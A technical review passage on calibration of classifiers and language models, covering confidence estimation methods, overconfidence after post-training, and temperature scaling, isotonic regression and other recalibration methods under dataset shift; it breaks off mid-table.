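An encoder with an output layer gives one probability per class, and the largest is its confidence. A language model that writes its answers can express the same answer in many ways, so researchers have to decide how to derive a confidence from its output. They mainly use token probabilities, a percentage the model writes, or agreement among repeated answers. A model can be well calibrated by one method and badly calibrated by another.

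### Three ways to read confidence

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. To get the probability of a whole answer, researchers multiply the probabilities of its T tokens:

$$P(\text{answer}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_T$$

Here $p_1$ is the probability of the first token given the question, and each later factor is the probability of the next token given the question and the tokens already written. In a multiple-choice test the answer can be a single letter, and its probability works much like a classifier's confidence. The product shrinks as answers get longer. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.95 each give only 0.60, so researchers often use the geometric mean, which is 0.95 here. The probability is also divided among different wordings of the same answer. A variant called P(True) avoids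 both problems. Researchers show the model its answer, ask whether it is correct, and use the probability of the token for "true".

Stated confidence is a percentage that the model writes along with its answer. Using it does not require access to token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. However, the percentage is generated text, and it may reflect how people usually write about their certainty. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that post-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state a confidence close to the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers are right.

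Researchers measure agreement, also called self-consistency, by asking a model the same question several times with some randomness in the choice of tokens. If eight of ten attempts give the same answer, that answer gets a confidence of 0.8. This measures how strongly the model favours an answer, which can differ from the chance that the answer is right, because a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it in every attempt.

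For models that write out their reasoning, when they state their confidence also matters. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the chance of solving a problem from the chance that a particular answer is right. Suppose a model solves a problem in six of ten attempts. Before an attempt, the correct confidence is 0.6. Afterwards, the reasoning may show whether that attempt succeeded, so the confidence should move towards 1 or 0. The confidence before and after an attempt can therefore differ even if both are calibrated.

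A model's stated confidence can also fail to reflect information that the model contains. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates from a model's internal activity how likely its answer is to be right, then alters that activity so that the stated percentage matches the estimate. This improved calibration by a factor of four to seven.

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, compared all three methods on nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The models solved mathematics problems, and six of them also answered factual questions. The Brier scores here concern only the chosen answer, so they run from 0 to 1:

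| Method | ECE, mathematics | ECE, factual questions | ECE, average | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, whole response | 0.102 | 0.293 | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Token probabilities, final answer only | 0.147 | 0.445 | 0.296 | 0.297 | 0.622 |
| Stated confidence | 0.135 | 0.401 | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| Agreement among 100 attempts | 0.037 | 0.144 | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |

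Agreement between responses was much better than the other methods at both calibration and ranking, but it requires generating 100 additional responses per question. Computing confidence from the final answer's tokens alone gave a higher ECE than using the whole response.

Confidence estimates based on agreement among repeated answers can still be less well calibrated under shift. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) grouped repeated attempts by their answer and averaged the stated confidence within the largest group. Without the paper's remedy, ECE was 17.6% on in-distribution benchmarks and 30.5% on other benchmarks.

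### What post-training changes

In early work, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that calibration improved with model size (*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*). They also introduced P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct. *Certainty robustness* (2026) reports that P(True) tracked accuracy in sufficiently large models.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that post-training made GPT-4's calibration worse. Post-training teaches a base model, which has only learned to predict text, to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Developers have since published little about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

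Independent tests of open models still find the same effect. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and post-trained versions of six models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They read confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters:

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy, base → post-trained | ECE, base → post-trained |
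|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 63% → 69% | 0.066 → 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 74% → 79% | 0.057 → 0.109 |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 68% → 73% | 0.043 → 0.242 |
| Qwen3 | 30 billion | 81% → 83% | 0.040 → 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 49% → 58% | 0.062 → 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 73% → 74% | 0.103 → 0.245 |

Among the base models, size made little difference to ECE in two families, and the larger model had a higher ECE in the third. After post-training, the larger model had a clearly lower ECE in every family, but this seems to come from its higher accuracy. Assuming the post-trained models were overconfident at every confidence level, average confidence was 97% in both Qwen3 models, at least 99% in both Gemma models, and 90% in the larger Llama model against 86% in the smaller one.

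Most of the increase in ECE came from the training itself, which added an average of 0.13. Putting the questions in chat format added about 0.03. Within the chat format, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that a model's confidence in an answer was 16 to 27 percentage points higher on average when the answer was presented as the model's own than when the same answer appeared in the user's message.

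Stated percentages were less well calibrated than letter probabilities. Their ECE was 0.41 to 0.71 in the post-trained models. These values exaggerate the overconfidence a user would see, because the models had to rate all four options of each question, three of which are wrong. A model that always wrote "100%" would have an ECE of 0.75 in this test.

One likely cause is reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers. Suppose that, given everything a model has learned, answer A is right with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4. Ordinary training, which minimises −log p, favours giving A its true probability of 0.6. Now suppose that training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model answers A with probability s, the expected reward is

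$$0.6\,s + 0.4\,(1 - s) = 0.4 + 0.2\,s$$

which is highest at s = 1. Training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, although A is still right only 60% of the time. In practice, developers often limit how far the model may move from its starting point, which weakens the effect.

An experiment in *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) supports this explanation. Reinforcement learning had degraded Qwen3-4B's calibration, and later supervised fine-tuning made its confidence well calibrated. However, *BaseCal* (2026) cites evidence that instruction tuning, a form of supervised training, can also cause overconfidence.

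### Stated confidence that hardly varies

A model's size seems to have little influence on the percentages it states. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested eleven post-trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on two sets of multiple-choice questions. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions. TruthfulQA contains questions for which a common misconception suggests a wrong answer. In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen used, the correct option always came first, so Shen shuffled the options before the test. The table gives the results for four models of the Qwen2.5 family:

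| Parameters | Accuracy, ARC → TruthfulQA | ECE, ARC → TruthfulQA | AUROC, ARC → TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.7% → 22.4% | 0.497 → 0.631 | 0.522 → 0.477 |
| 3 billion | 75.0% → 59.0% | 0.229 → 0.389 | 0.554 → 0.537 |
| 7 billion | 87.9% → 69.2% | 0.043 → 0.211 | 0.579 → 0.581 |
| 14 billion | 91.8% → 78.5% | 0.023 → 0.129 | 0.655 → 0.629 |

ECE fell as the models grew, but the median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both sets. Larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy came closer to this nearly constant confidence. On the harder questions, ECE rose by roughly as much as accuracy fell at all four sizes, so even the largest model barely lowered its stated confidence.

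High accuracy did not guarantee a useful ranking of answers by confidence either. Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters answered 89% of the ARC questions correctly, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.509, which made it almost useless for finding the wrong answers.

Some larger commercial models vary their stated confidence. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 of them 200 unpublished questions. Some questions required calculation or spatial reasoning, some asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and some were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range of percentages and was right more often when its stated confidence was higher. It was underconfident on all four types of question.

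Within each generation, the larger model had the better Brier score. The widest gap was between Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.103) and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (0.367). A guess with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.188, and five of the 15 models did worse. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so these results do not show how much of the larger models' advantage comes from better calibration.

Allowing a model to reason for longer may help too. GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 with low reasoning effort and about 0.12 with standard or high effort. But accuracy can distort this comparison as well. Yang and colleagues adjusted for accuracy when comparing models with and without reasoning, as they did for models of different sizes. In one test, both versions rated the same pool of answers, which removes the difference in how often they answer correctly. When confidence was measured by agreement, 65% of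 the rankings reversed.

### Two sizes of Qwen3 under shift

None of these comparisons tests models on data that differ from their fine-tuning data. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does, using Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The prompt lists numbered options, and the model's confidence comes from the token probabilities of the option numbers. Because the models act as classifiers, the results may not apply to free-text answers or to confidence that a model states as a percentage.

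Saeed and colleagues fine-tuned both models on news topics, film reviews, yes-or-no questions and school science. They then fitted a temperature on held-out data from the same four tasks. The nine shifted test sets include three new subject areas, news with different class frequencies, requests that fit none of the listed categories, and familiar questions with reordered, reworded or additional options. The table compares the original models with the fine-tuned and temperature-scaled ones:

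| Shifted data | 0.6 billion, accuracy | 0.6 billion, ECE | 4 billion, accuracy | 4 billion, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customers' requests, 77 classes | 18.4% → 19.2% | 0.472 → 0.108 | 55.4% → 56.3% | 0.400 → 0.128 |
| Financial tweets, 20 classes | 27.6% → 38.2% | 0.582 → 0.114 | 60.2% → 59.5% | 0.375 → 0.167 |
| MMLU | 43.4% → 46.5% | 0.346 → 0.095 | 71.0% → 71.3% | 0.260 → 0.077 |
| Average of all nine sets | 57.5% → 64.2% | 0.289 → 0.087 | 80.4% → 80.1% | 0.182 → 0.078 |

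Before treatment, the larger model's average ECE was 0.107 lower than the smaller model's, but afterwards the difference was only 0.009. Fine-tuning alone brought both models to an average ECE of 0.126. On the bank requests and the tweets, the smaller model had the lower ECE after treatment, although it was far less accurate.

The larger model's initial advantage came from higher accuracy, not lower confidence. Assuming both original models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence on the shifted sets was about 86% for the smaller model and 99% for the larger. This is clearest on the bank requests, where the smaller model's confidence was about 26 points lower than on the four original tasks, while the larger model's was only 4 points lower.

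The untreated results provide little evidence about shift, because those models had not yet been fine-tuned on the four original tasks, so the new subject areas were just harder tasks. They are a shift for the treated models, but the comparison between those models is not perfectly controlled. The smaller model was trained on 500 examples per task and the larger one on 250, and their developers had post-trained them differently. Two models are also too few to establish a trend with size.

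The two models were not equally useful, despite their similar ECE. After fine-tuning, the larger model was better at ranking its answers, with an AUROC of about 0.80, compared with about 0.75 for the smaller one. The smaller model got 30% to 60% of its answers wrong on the 5% of bank requests and tweets where it was most confident.

### An encoder and a generative model on financial text

Calibration and ranking can also move in opposite directions under shift. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained two models on about 1,000 sentences from US company filings to find the names of people, organisations and places. It tested them on about 300 sentences each from other filings, financial news and tweets about general topics. The models were a BERT encoder, which labels each word, and the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which writes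 out a list of the names it finds.

F1 runs from 0 to 100 here and covers both missed and false names. The generative model appears twice, with confidence read either from the token probabilities of each name or from agreement among five attempts:

| Measure | Model and method | Filings | News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | BERT | 70.3 | 38.3 | 24.1 |
| F1 | Qwen2.5 | 37.4 | 22.6 | 26.7 |
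| AUROC | BERT | 0.922 | 0.633 | 0.615 |
| AUROC | Qwen2.5, name probabilities | 0.801 | 0.690 | 0.721 |
| AUROC | Qwen2.5, agreement | 0.690 | 0.671 | 0.682 |
| ECE | BERT | 0.102 | 0.071 | 0.074 |
| ECE | Qwen2.5, name probabilities | 0.362 | 0.407 | 0.370 |
| ECE | Qwen2.5, agreement | 0.116 | 0.120 | 0.100 |

On filings, BERT's confidence separated right names from wrong ones very well. On news and tweets it lost most of this ability, and the generative model ranked its own answers better. But BERT's ECE did not get worse, because its confidence fell along with its accuracy. Only 39% of the names it found in the news were right, and its ECE there was 0.071, so its average confidence was at most 46%.

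By contrast, the generative model's name probabilities kept more of their ranking ability but were badly overconfident on all three sets. On news, the model got 31% of the names right, and its average confidence was about 71%, assuming it was overconfident throughout.

Zheng and colleagues also tried the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the whole output. This gave the generative model its best AUROC on filings (0.839), but only 0.626 on tweets. They suggest that the AUROC on tweets is low because the mean includes the list's brackets and labels, which the model predicts almost perfectly on any kind of text. For example, if an output has 20 such tokens with probabilities near 1 and two name tokens with probabilities of 0.5, the geometric mean is 0.94.

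Agreement was much better calibrated overall, but on the news and the tweets, accuracy dropped in the group of names with the highest agreement, where a user would rely on it most. The model often mistook a prominent capitalised word for a name in all five attempts.

This study does not show that generative models in general keep their ranking ability better. BERT and Qwen2.5 differ in size, architecture and pretraining, and Zheng and colleagues scored the two models' answers by slightly different rules. They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, but only once. The AUROC of its name probabilities fell from 0.729 on news to 0.638 on tweets, close to BERT's 0.615. With 300 sentences per set, small differences in ECE are unreliable.

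### Whether small models can rank their own answers

Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026) found in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* that small models can tell their better answers from their worse ones, as might be expected if larger models are better calibrated mainly because they are more accurate. They tested GPT-4.1 and four open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on TruthfulQA, MMLU and questions from medical entrance exams. The models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list.

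Accuracy was lower for smaller models and more specialised questions, ranging from about 74% for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA to about 20% for the smallest model on the medical questions. Each model's best AUROC stayed between 0.62 and 0.74 on all three sets, with no trend by size. On MMLU and the medical questions, the smallest model ranked its answers better than GPT-4.1 did.

This is evidence about ranking only. Kapikiran and colleagues call AUROC "Calibration-AUC", but they did not measure ECE or otherwise test how closely confidence matches accuracy.

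The way the study chose its scores also weakens the result. It computed nine confidence scores for each model and reported the best one for each set of questions, which a user could not identify without labelled answers. In six of the 15 cases, the best score was a plain token probability, which involves no self-evaluation. P(True), the simplest form of self-evaluation, worked no better than chance for the largest open model, GPT-OSS-120B. For the other models, its AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, again with no clear trend by size. The five models come from different families, so differences in training could hide an effect of size.

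Shen's results suggest that there may be a lower limit on model size. Models with fewer than 2 billion parameters had an AUROC near 0.5, which is chance level, while the smallest model that Kapikiran and colleagues tested has 3 billion. The two studies also measured confidence differently, and a model's stated percentage may miss a ranking that its token probabilities would show.

The same ranking ability is also less useful when accuracy is low. Suppose a confidence threshold accepts half of a model's right answers and 18% of its wrong ones, which is plausible for an AUROC of 0.74. If the model is right on 70 of 100 questions, the threshold accepts about 40 answers, of which 35 are right. If the model is right on only 20, it accepts about 24, of which 10 are right.

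## Temperature scaling and why it fails on shifted data

Many of the models described so far are overconfident at almost every level of confidence. Temperature scaling can reduce this overconfidence by using a single number to lower all their confidences. Guo and colleagues brought it to neural networks in 2017, and it is probably still the most widely used post-hoc recalibration method. It works well on data like those used to fit it, but under dataset shift it often helps less and sometimes makes calibration worse.

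### Fitting a temperature

The method has three steps:

1. Hold out some labelled examples that the model did not see in training.
2. Find the temperature T that gives the lowest average log loss on these examples.
3. Divide the logits of every new input by T before applying softmax.

The new probability of class k is

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the logits for an input are 4, 2 and 0. At T = 1, which leaves the logits unchanged, the largest probability is 0.87. At T = 2 the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the largest probability falls to 0.67. At T = 0.5 they become 8, 4 and 0, and it rises to 0.98. A temperature above 1 therefore corrects overconfidence, and one below 1 corrects underconfidence.

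Temperature scaling divides all logits by the same positive number T, which keeps them in the same order, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change. It also works on models that output only probabilities, because raising each probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the sum of these powers is equivalent to dividing the logits by T.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, write the loss in terms of α = 1/T. For n held-out examples with true classes $y_i$, it is

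$$L(\alpha) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\log\sum_k e^{\alpha z_{ik}} - \alpha z_{i,y_i}\Bigr]$$

This function is convex, which means that it has no separate valleys in which a search could get stuck. At its lowest point the slope is zero, so

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_{i,y_i} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_k p_{ik}\, z_{ik}$$

The left side is the average logit of the true class. The right side is what that average would be if the true classes were drawn from the model's scaled probabilities.

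### What one number can correct

The condition above matches only one average over the whole held-out set, because temperature scaling has only one parameter. Suppose a classifier of skin photographs produces the logits 4, 2 and 0 for sharp and blurred pictures alike, but is right on 80% of the sharp ones and 54% of the blurred ones. With equal numbers of both, accuracy is 67%. A temperature of 2 lowers every confidence from 0.87 to 0.67, which calibrates the model on this mixture. But it is still underconfident by 13 points on sharp pictures and overconfident by 13 points on blurred ones. At a clinic that produces only blurred pictures, it would therefore be overconfident by 13 points overall.

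Temperature scaling also moves every confidence in the same direction. If a model is overconfident in its high-confidence predictions and underconfident in its low-confidence ones, correcting one error makes the other worse.

### The best temperature depends on the data

Consider a two-class model whose logits differ by the same margin d on every input, and which is right with frequency a. The best temperature makes its confidence equal to a, which gives

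$$T = \frac{d}{\ln\bigl(a/(1-a)\bigr)}$$

With a margin of 4 and an accuracy of 88%, the best temperature is 2.0. If a shift reduces the margin to 3 and the accuracy to 65%, the best temperature rises to 4.8. Keeping the old temperature of 2.0 gives a confidence gap of +0.17 on the shifted data, which is smaller than the +0.30 gap without scaling but still large.

Because the loss is convex, we can predict when a temperature fitted on the original data will help on shifted data. Scaling changes the temperature from 1 to the fitted value. If the fitted value lies between 1 and the best temperature for the shifted data, scaling always lowers log loss on that data. If the two temperatures are on opposite sides of 1, scaling always raises it. If they are on the same side but the fitted value is farther from 1, log loss can rise or fall. ECE usually follows the same pattern, but is not guaranteed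 to.

Desai and Durrett fitted temperatures for BERT and RoBERTa on both the original and the shifted data of their three tasks. The last column gives ECE on the shifted data, in percent, before and after scaling with the temperature from the original data:

| Model | Data | Best temperature, original → shifted | ECE on shifted data, untreated → scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI → MNLI | 1.20 → 1.41 | 7.03 → 3.61 |
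| BERT | QQP → TwitterPPDB | 1.34 → 2.91 | 8.51 → 7.15 |
| BERT | SWAG → HellaSWAG | 0.99 → 3.61 | 12.62 → 12.83 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI → MNLI | 1.16 → 1.25 | 3.62 → 1.46 |
| RoBERTa | QQP → TwitterPPDB | 1.39 → 2.79 | 9.55 → 7.86 |
| RoBERTa | SWAG → HellaSWAG | 1.10 → 2.77 | 11.93 → 11.22 |

On the original data, scaling reduced ECE to 1.14% or less in all six cases. On MNLI, where the best temperature had hardly changed, it cut ECE by almost half for BERT and by 60% for RoBERTa. On HellaSWAG it barely changed ECE, and BERT's rose slightly because its fitted temperature was just below 1.

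BERT's ECE on SWAG itself fell from 2.49% to 0.85%, even though dividing logits by 0.99 barely changes any confidence. The ECE values are averages over five training runs, so 0.99 may also be an average of temperatures above and below 1.

Desai and Durrett suggest that the best temperature may grow with the degree of shift, but this temperature seems to reflect overconfidence more than lost accuracy. On TwitterPPDB, both encoders lost less than 5 points of accuracy, while their best temperatures roughly doubled.

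Language models show the same dependence. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested four post-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and general knowledge. They used one temperature fitted on questions of the same kind and one from a different domain, in which the training data were Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and responses:

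| Model | Temperature, same kind | Temperature, other domain | ECE, untreated | ECE, same kind | ECE, other domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 2.18 | 0.53 | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 |
| Vicuna | 1.42 | 0.85 | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 |
| OLMo 2 | 1.98 | 1.48 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 |
| Mistral | 6.44 | 2.00 | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 |

All four models follow the rule. OLMo 2 and Mistral improved because both of their temperatures were above 1. Llama 3.1 and Vicuna got worse because the temperature from the other domain was below 1, which made already overconfident models more confident. Jin and colleagues give few details about how they fitted the temperatures for the other domain, so the values may not be typical. The experiment still shows how badly a temperature can transfer between tasks for the same model.

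### Partial improvement on images and dialogue

In the benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues, temperature scaling improved the two corrupted image sets but not the advertising data. The table gives the quartiles of ECE over all shifted test sets, before and after scaling:

| Data | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.057 → 0.022 | 0.127 → 0.049 | 0.288 → 0.180 |
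| ImageNet | 0.057 → 0.031 | 0.102 → 0.072 | 0.164 → 0.129 |
| Criteo | 0.041 → 0.055 | 0.097 → 0.113 | 0.135 → 0.149 |

On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling reduced the median calibration error by 61% but the upper quartile by only 38%. On ImageNet, the reductions were 29% and 21%. The benefit shrinks because the temperature is fixed while the model's overconfidence grows with the severity of the corruption. Ensembles had much lower upper quartiles on both datasets without recalibration.

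The Brier score improved far less than ECE. Its median on ImageNet fell only from 0.733 to 0.726, because most of the score reflects how well the model tells 1,000 classes apart, which temperature scaling changes little.

Temperature scaling had mixed results on inputs from outside the training classes. It gave the most evenly spread probabilities of all the methods when the CIFAR-10 networks received photographs of house numbers, but in the newsgroup experiment it hardly raised uncertainty on messages from unfamiliar groups.

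Lee, Park and Choi (2021) report more favourable results for dialogue in *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty under Distributional Shift on Dialogue Dataset*. They fine-tuned BERT to pick the right reply to a conversation from ten candidates. For one shifted test set, they replaced words with synonyms that never occur in the training data. For the other, they deleted the earliest turns of conversations with six turns of context.

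| Test conversations | Accuracy, single model | ECE, untreated | ECE, scaled | ECE, ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 0.035 | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| 20% of words replaced | 79% | 0.072 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| 50% of words replaced | 44% | 0.259 | 0.156 | 0.183 |
| Five of six turns deleted | 74% | 0.093 | 0.031 | 0.056 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that temperature scaling could be an efficient way to stay robust under shift, whereas Ovadia and colleagues conclude that it falls short. Their results are more similar than their conclusions. Scaling cut ECE by 40% on the most heavily altered conversations and by 38% at the upper quartile of CIFAR-10. With an ECE of 0.156, the scaled model was also still far from calibrated. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 60% while it was right 44% of the time.

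The comparison with ensembles does differ, as they had a higher ECE than the scaled model on all of these sets. All five members started from the same pretrained BERT, and Xiao and colleagues also found that ensembles of pretrained encoders improve calibration less than expected. The dialogue ensemble was still more accurate than the scaled model and had the better Brier score, at 0.699 against 0.737 with half the words replaced. A user who can run five models would still have reason to prefer it.

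### When scaling makes calibration worse

On Criteo, temperature scaling raised all three quartiles of ECE and worsened the Brier score and log loss, probably because the fitted temperature was slightly below 1. The model was overconfident on the shifted data, so a moderate temperature above 1 would have lowered the log loss. A fitted temperature below 1 would mean the model was mildly underconfident on the original data. This is plausible because Ovadia and colleagues trained it for only one pass over the data, so the logits had little opportunity to grow too large.

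The newer image models tested by Hekler and colleagues are a clearer case, since they are known to be underconfident on ImageNet. Temperature scaling corrects this well on ImageNet, where it cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016, compared with a drop from 0.038 to 0.021 for ViT, an older model. But under shift, the correction can remove underconfidence that had been offsetting the effect of the shift.

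The two invented models from the earlier discussion of this offset show how. Both are right 86% of the time on the original data and 74% on the shifted data, and each gives all its answers the same confidence. Assuming two classes, the temperatures that calibrate them on the original data are 0.70 and 1.15:

| | Confidence on shifted data, untreated → scaled | Confidence gap on shifted data, untreated → scaled |
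|---|---|---|
| Starts underconfident | 0.73 → 0.81 | −0.01 → +0.07 |
| Starts overconfident | 0.84 → 0.81 | +0.10 → +0.07 |

After scaling, the models are equally overconfident. For the first model, the best temperature on the shifted data is 0.95, so the fitted value of 0.70 correctly raises confidence but raises it far too much. Under a stronger shift, with an accuracy of 50% and a confidence of 0.62, scaling would widen the gap between confidence and accuracy from +0.12 to +0.17.

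Hekler and colleagues measured this effect in EVA. At the two highest corruption severities, temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.018 and 0.034, and the three other recalibration methods they tried also raised it. Recalibration raised EVA's ECE even on ImageNet-V2, which is a mild shift. ConvNeXt, which starts out more underconfident, improved greatly on ImageNet-V2 but got worse on ImageNet-A. ResNet and ViT improved on both sets, but more on ImageNet-V2. Temperature scaling hardly changed Swin's calibration, with or without a shift.

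The fitted temperature can therefore warn that scaling may do harm under shift. Most shifts in published tests make models overconfident, so a temperature above 1 usually still helps, but corrects too little. A temperature below 1 raises the model's confidence and so worsens its overconfidence on harder inputs. The harmful cases here fit this pattern, as far as their temperatures are known or can be inferred. The pattern would reverse under a shift towards easier inputs, where a temperature above 1 would be the warning sign.

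Finding the right temperature for the new data takes information about those data, which some of the methods designed for shift use.

### Isotonic regression and splines

More flexible methods can correct errors that vary with the level of confidence. Isotonic regression, for example, fits a step function that maps old confidence to new. It picks the function with the smallest squared error on the held-out data, requiring only that the function never decreases.

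Suppose three equally large groups of predictions have confidences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and are right 55%, 75% and 65% of the time. Accuracy falls from the second group to the third, so the method merges them and gives both their joint accuracy, 70%. The new confidences are 0.55, 0.70 and 0.70. A drawback of merging is that the model no longer distinguishes between predictions originally at 0.7 and 0.8.

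Spline calibration fits a smooth curve. One common version adds a penalty for curvature, which stops the curve from following every chance fluctuation in the held-out data. Another fits the curve to cumulative totals, which are less noisy, and then takes its slope.

Hekler and colleagues found that on ImageNet, splines and an accuracy-preserving version of isotonic regression had a lower ECE than temperature scaling for all six models. This lead narrowed as corruption became more severe, and in some cases it reversed. For ViT at the highest severity, temperature scaling had a lower ECE than both.

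A plausible explanation is that the flexible methods fit the detailed relation between confidence and accuracy on the original data, which changes under shift. Since they use only the model's output, they also make the same adjustment to a sharp and a blurred picture if the model gives both the same probabilities. Their extra flexibility therefore does not address the main cause of miscalibration under shift.

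Their lead was not consistent even without a shift. On the four medical datasets, temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable methods. Some of these datasets are small, and a flexible function can easily overfit a small held-out sample. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because these two methods were also the most reliable on the retinal scans, by far the largest of the four datasets.

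### A benchmark of nearly 2,000 experiments

CalArena, by Berta and colleagues, is the broadest comparison of recalibration methods so far. Each of its nearly 2,000 experiments pairs a trained model with a dataset. Most use tabular data, and the rest use images, with some drawing on the ImageNet and medical predictions of Hekler and colleagues. CalArena fits every method on held-out predictions and ranks the methods by how much they improve the Brier score on test data.

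The Brier score normally mixes calibration with discrimination, but the comparison here is fair because recalibration uses only the model's output and so cannot add information that distinguishes one input from another. Any improvement in the score must come from better calibration. If a method discards information, as isotonic regression does when it merges groups, the score also reflects that loss.

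ECE gives a very different ranking. The table shows average improvements over 832 two-class experiments, where a negative number means the method did harm. The quantile histogram in the last row sorts predictions into about ten equally filled bins and replaces each confidence with the observed frequency in its bin.

| Method | Improvement in Brier score | Improvement in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic scaling | 0.0036 | 0.0092 |
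| Spline calibration | 0.0035 | 0.0103 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.0024 | 0.0067 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.0023 | 0.0181 |
| Quantile histogram | −0.0044 | 0.0244 |

The full ranking has 20 entries, including the untreated model. The histogram method came first by ECE and last by Brier score. ECE uses bins, so it favours methods that also use bins and does not measure the information they lose. The improvements in Brier score were small and varied widely between datasets, and no method consistently beat the untreated models on these tasks. Recalibration much more clearly helped image networks.

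The best method depends on the number of classes:

- With two classes, the leading methods are simple extensions of temperature scaling. Platt scaling adds a constant to the scaled logit, and quadratic scaling also adds a squared term.
- With several classes, structured matrix scaling ranked first on average. It computes each new logit from all the old ones, and penalties limit its many parameters when held-out data are scarce. Without suitable penalties, methods of the same form barely improved on temperature scaling.
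- With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, ensemble temperature scaling beat nearly every competitor. Despite its name, it needs only one model: it averages the scaled probabilities, the original ones and a uniform guess, with fitted weights.

The ImageNet result seems to contradict Hekler and colleagues, who found isotonic regression better than both kinds of temperature scaling, but the two studies used different versions of isotonic regression and different measures. Hekler and colleagues used a version that preserves accuracy and judged it mainly by the ECE of the chosen class. Berta and colleagues fitted a separate isotonic function for each of the 1,000 classes and judged the whole list of probabilities. Their version made the models worse than no recalibration.

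None of CalArena's seven groups of experiments deliberately tests recalibration under dataset shift, and none includes language models. This gap is common. Virdee (2026) observes in *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* that most evaluations report aggregate performance without testing whether it holds under different operating conditions. CalArena's ranking is good evidence for choosing a method when new data resemble the held-out data. Isotonic regression and splines lead by less on corrupted images, which is a reason to expect smaller differences between methods, and possibly a different order, when new data differ from the held-out data.

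## Recalibration and training methods designed for shift

A temperature fitted on the original data usually corrects too little on harder data, because the original data do not show how far accuracy will fall. Some methods train the model to be less confident without using any further information. Others use unrelated images, distances to the training data, artificial corruption, or data from the new setting, with or without labels.

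### Training for lower confidence

Two changes to the loss remove the incentive to keep enlarging the logits. Label smoothing, as described earlier, softens the usual targets $y_k$ of 1 and 0:

$$\tilde y_k = (1-\lambda)\,y_k + \frac{\lambda}{K}$$

Entropy regularisation keeps the usual targets but subtracts a multiple of the entropy H, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread:

$$L = -\log p_y - \alpha H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

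Roschewitz and colleagues used label smoothing with λ = 0.05 and entropy regularisation with α = 0.1. In ordinary training with two classes, the loss on a training example keeps falling as the correct class's logit rises further above the other. With label smoothing of this strength, the loss is lowest when the logits differ by 3.7, which gives a confidence of 0.975. With entropy regularisation alone, it is lowest at a difference of about 10.

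Desai and Durrett fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa with a variant of label smoothing that gives the correct class a target of 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 among the other classes. The table compares ECE after ordinary training and after label smoothing, in percent and without recalibration:

| Model | Data | ECE on original data, ordinary → smoothed | ECE on shifted data, ordinary → smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
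| BERT | SNLI → MNLI | 2.54 → 7.12 | 7.03 → 3.74 |
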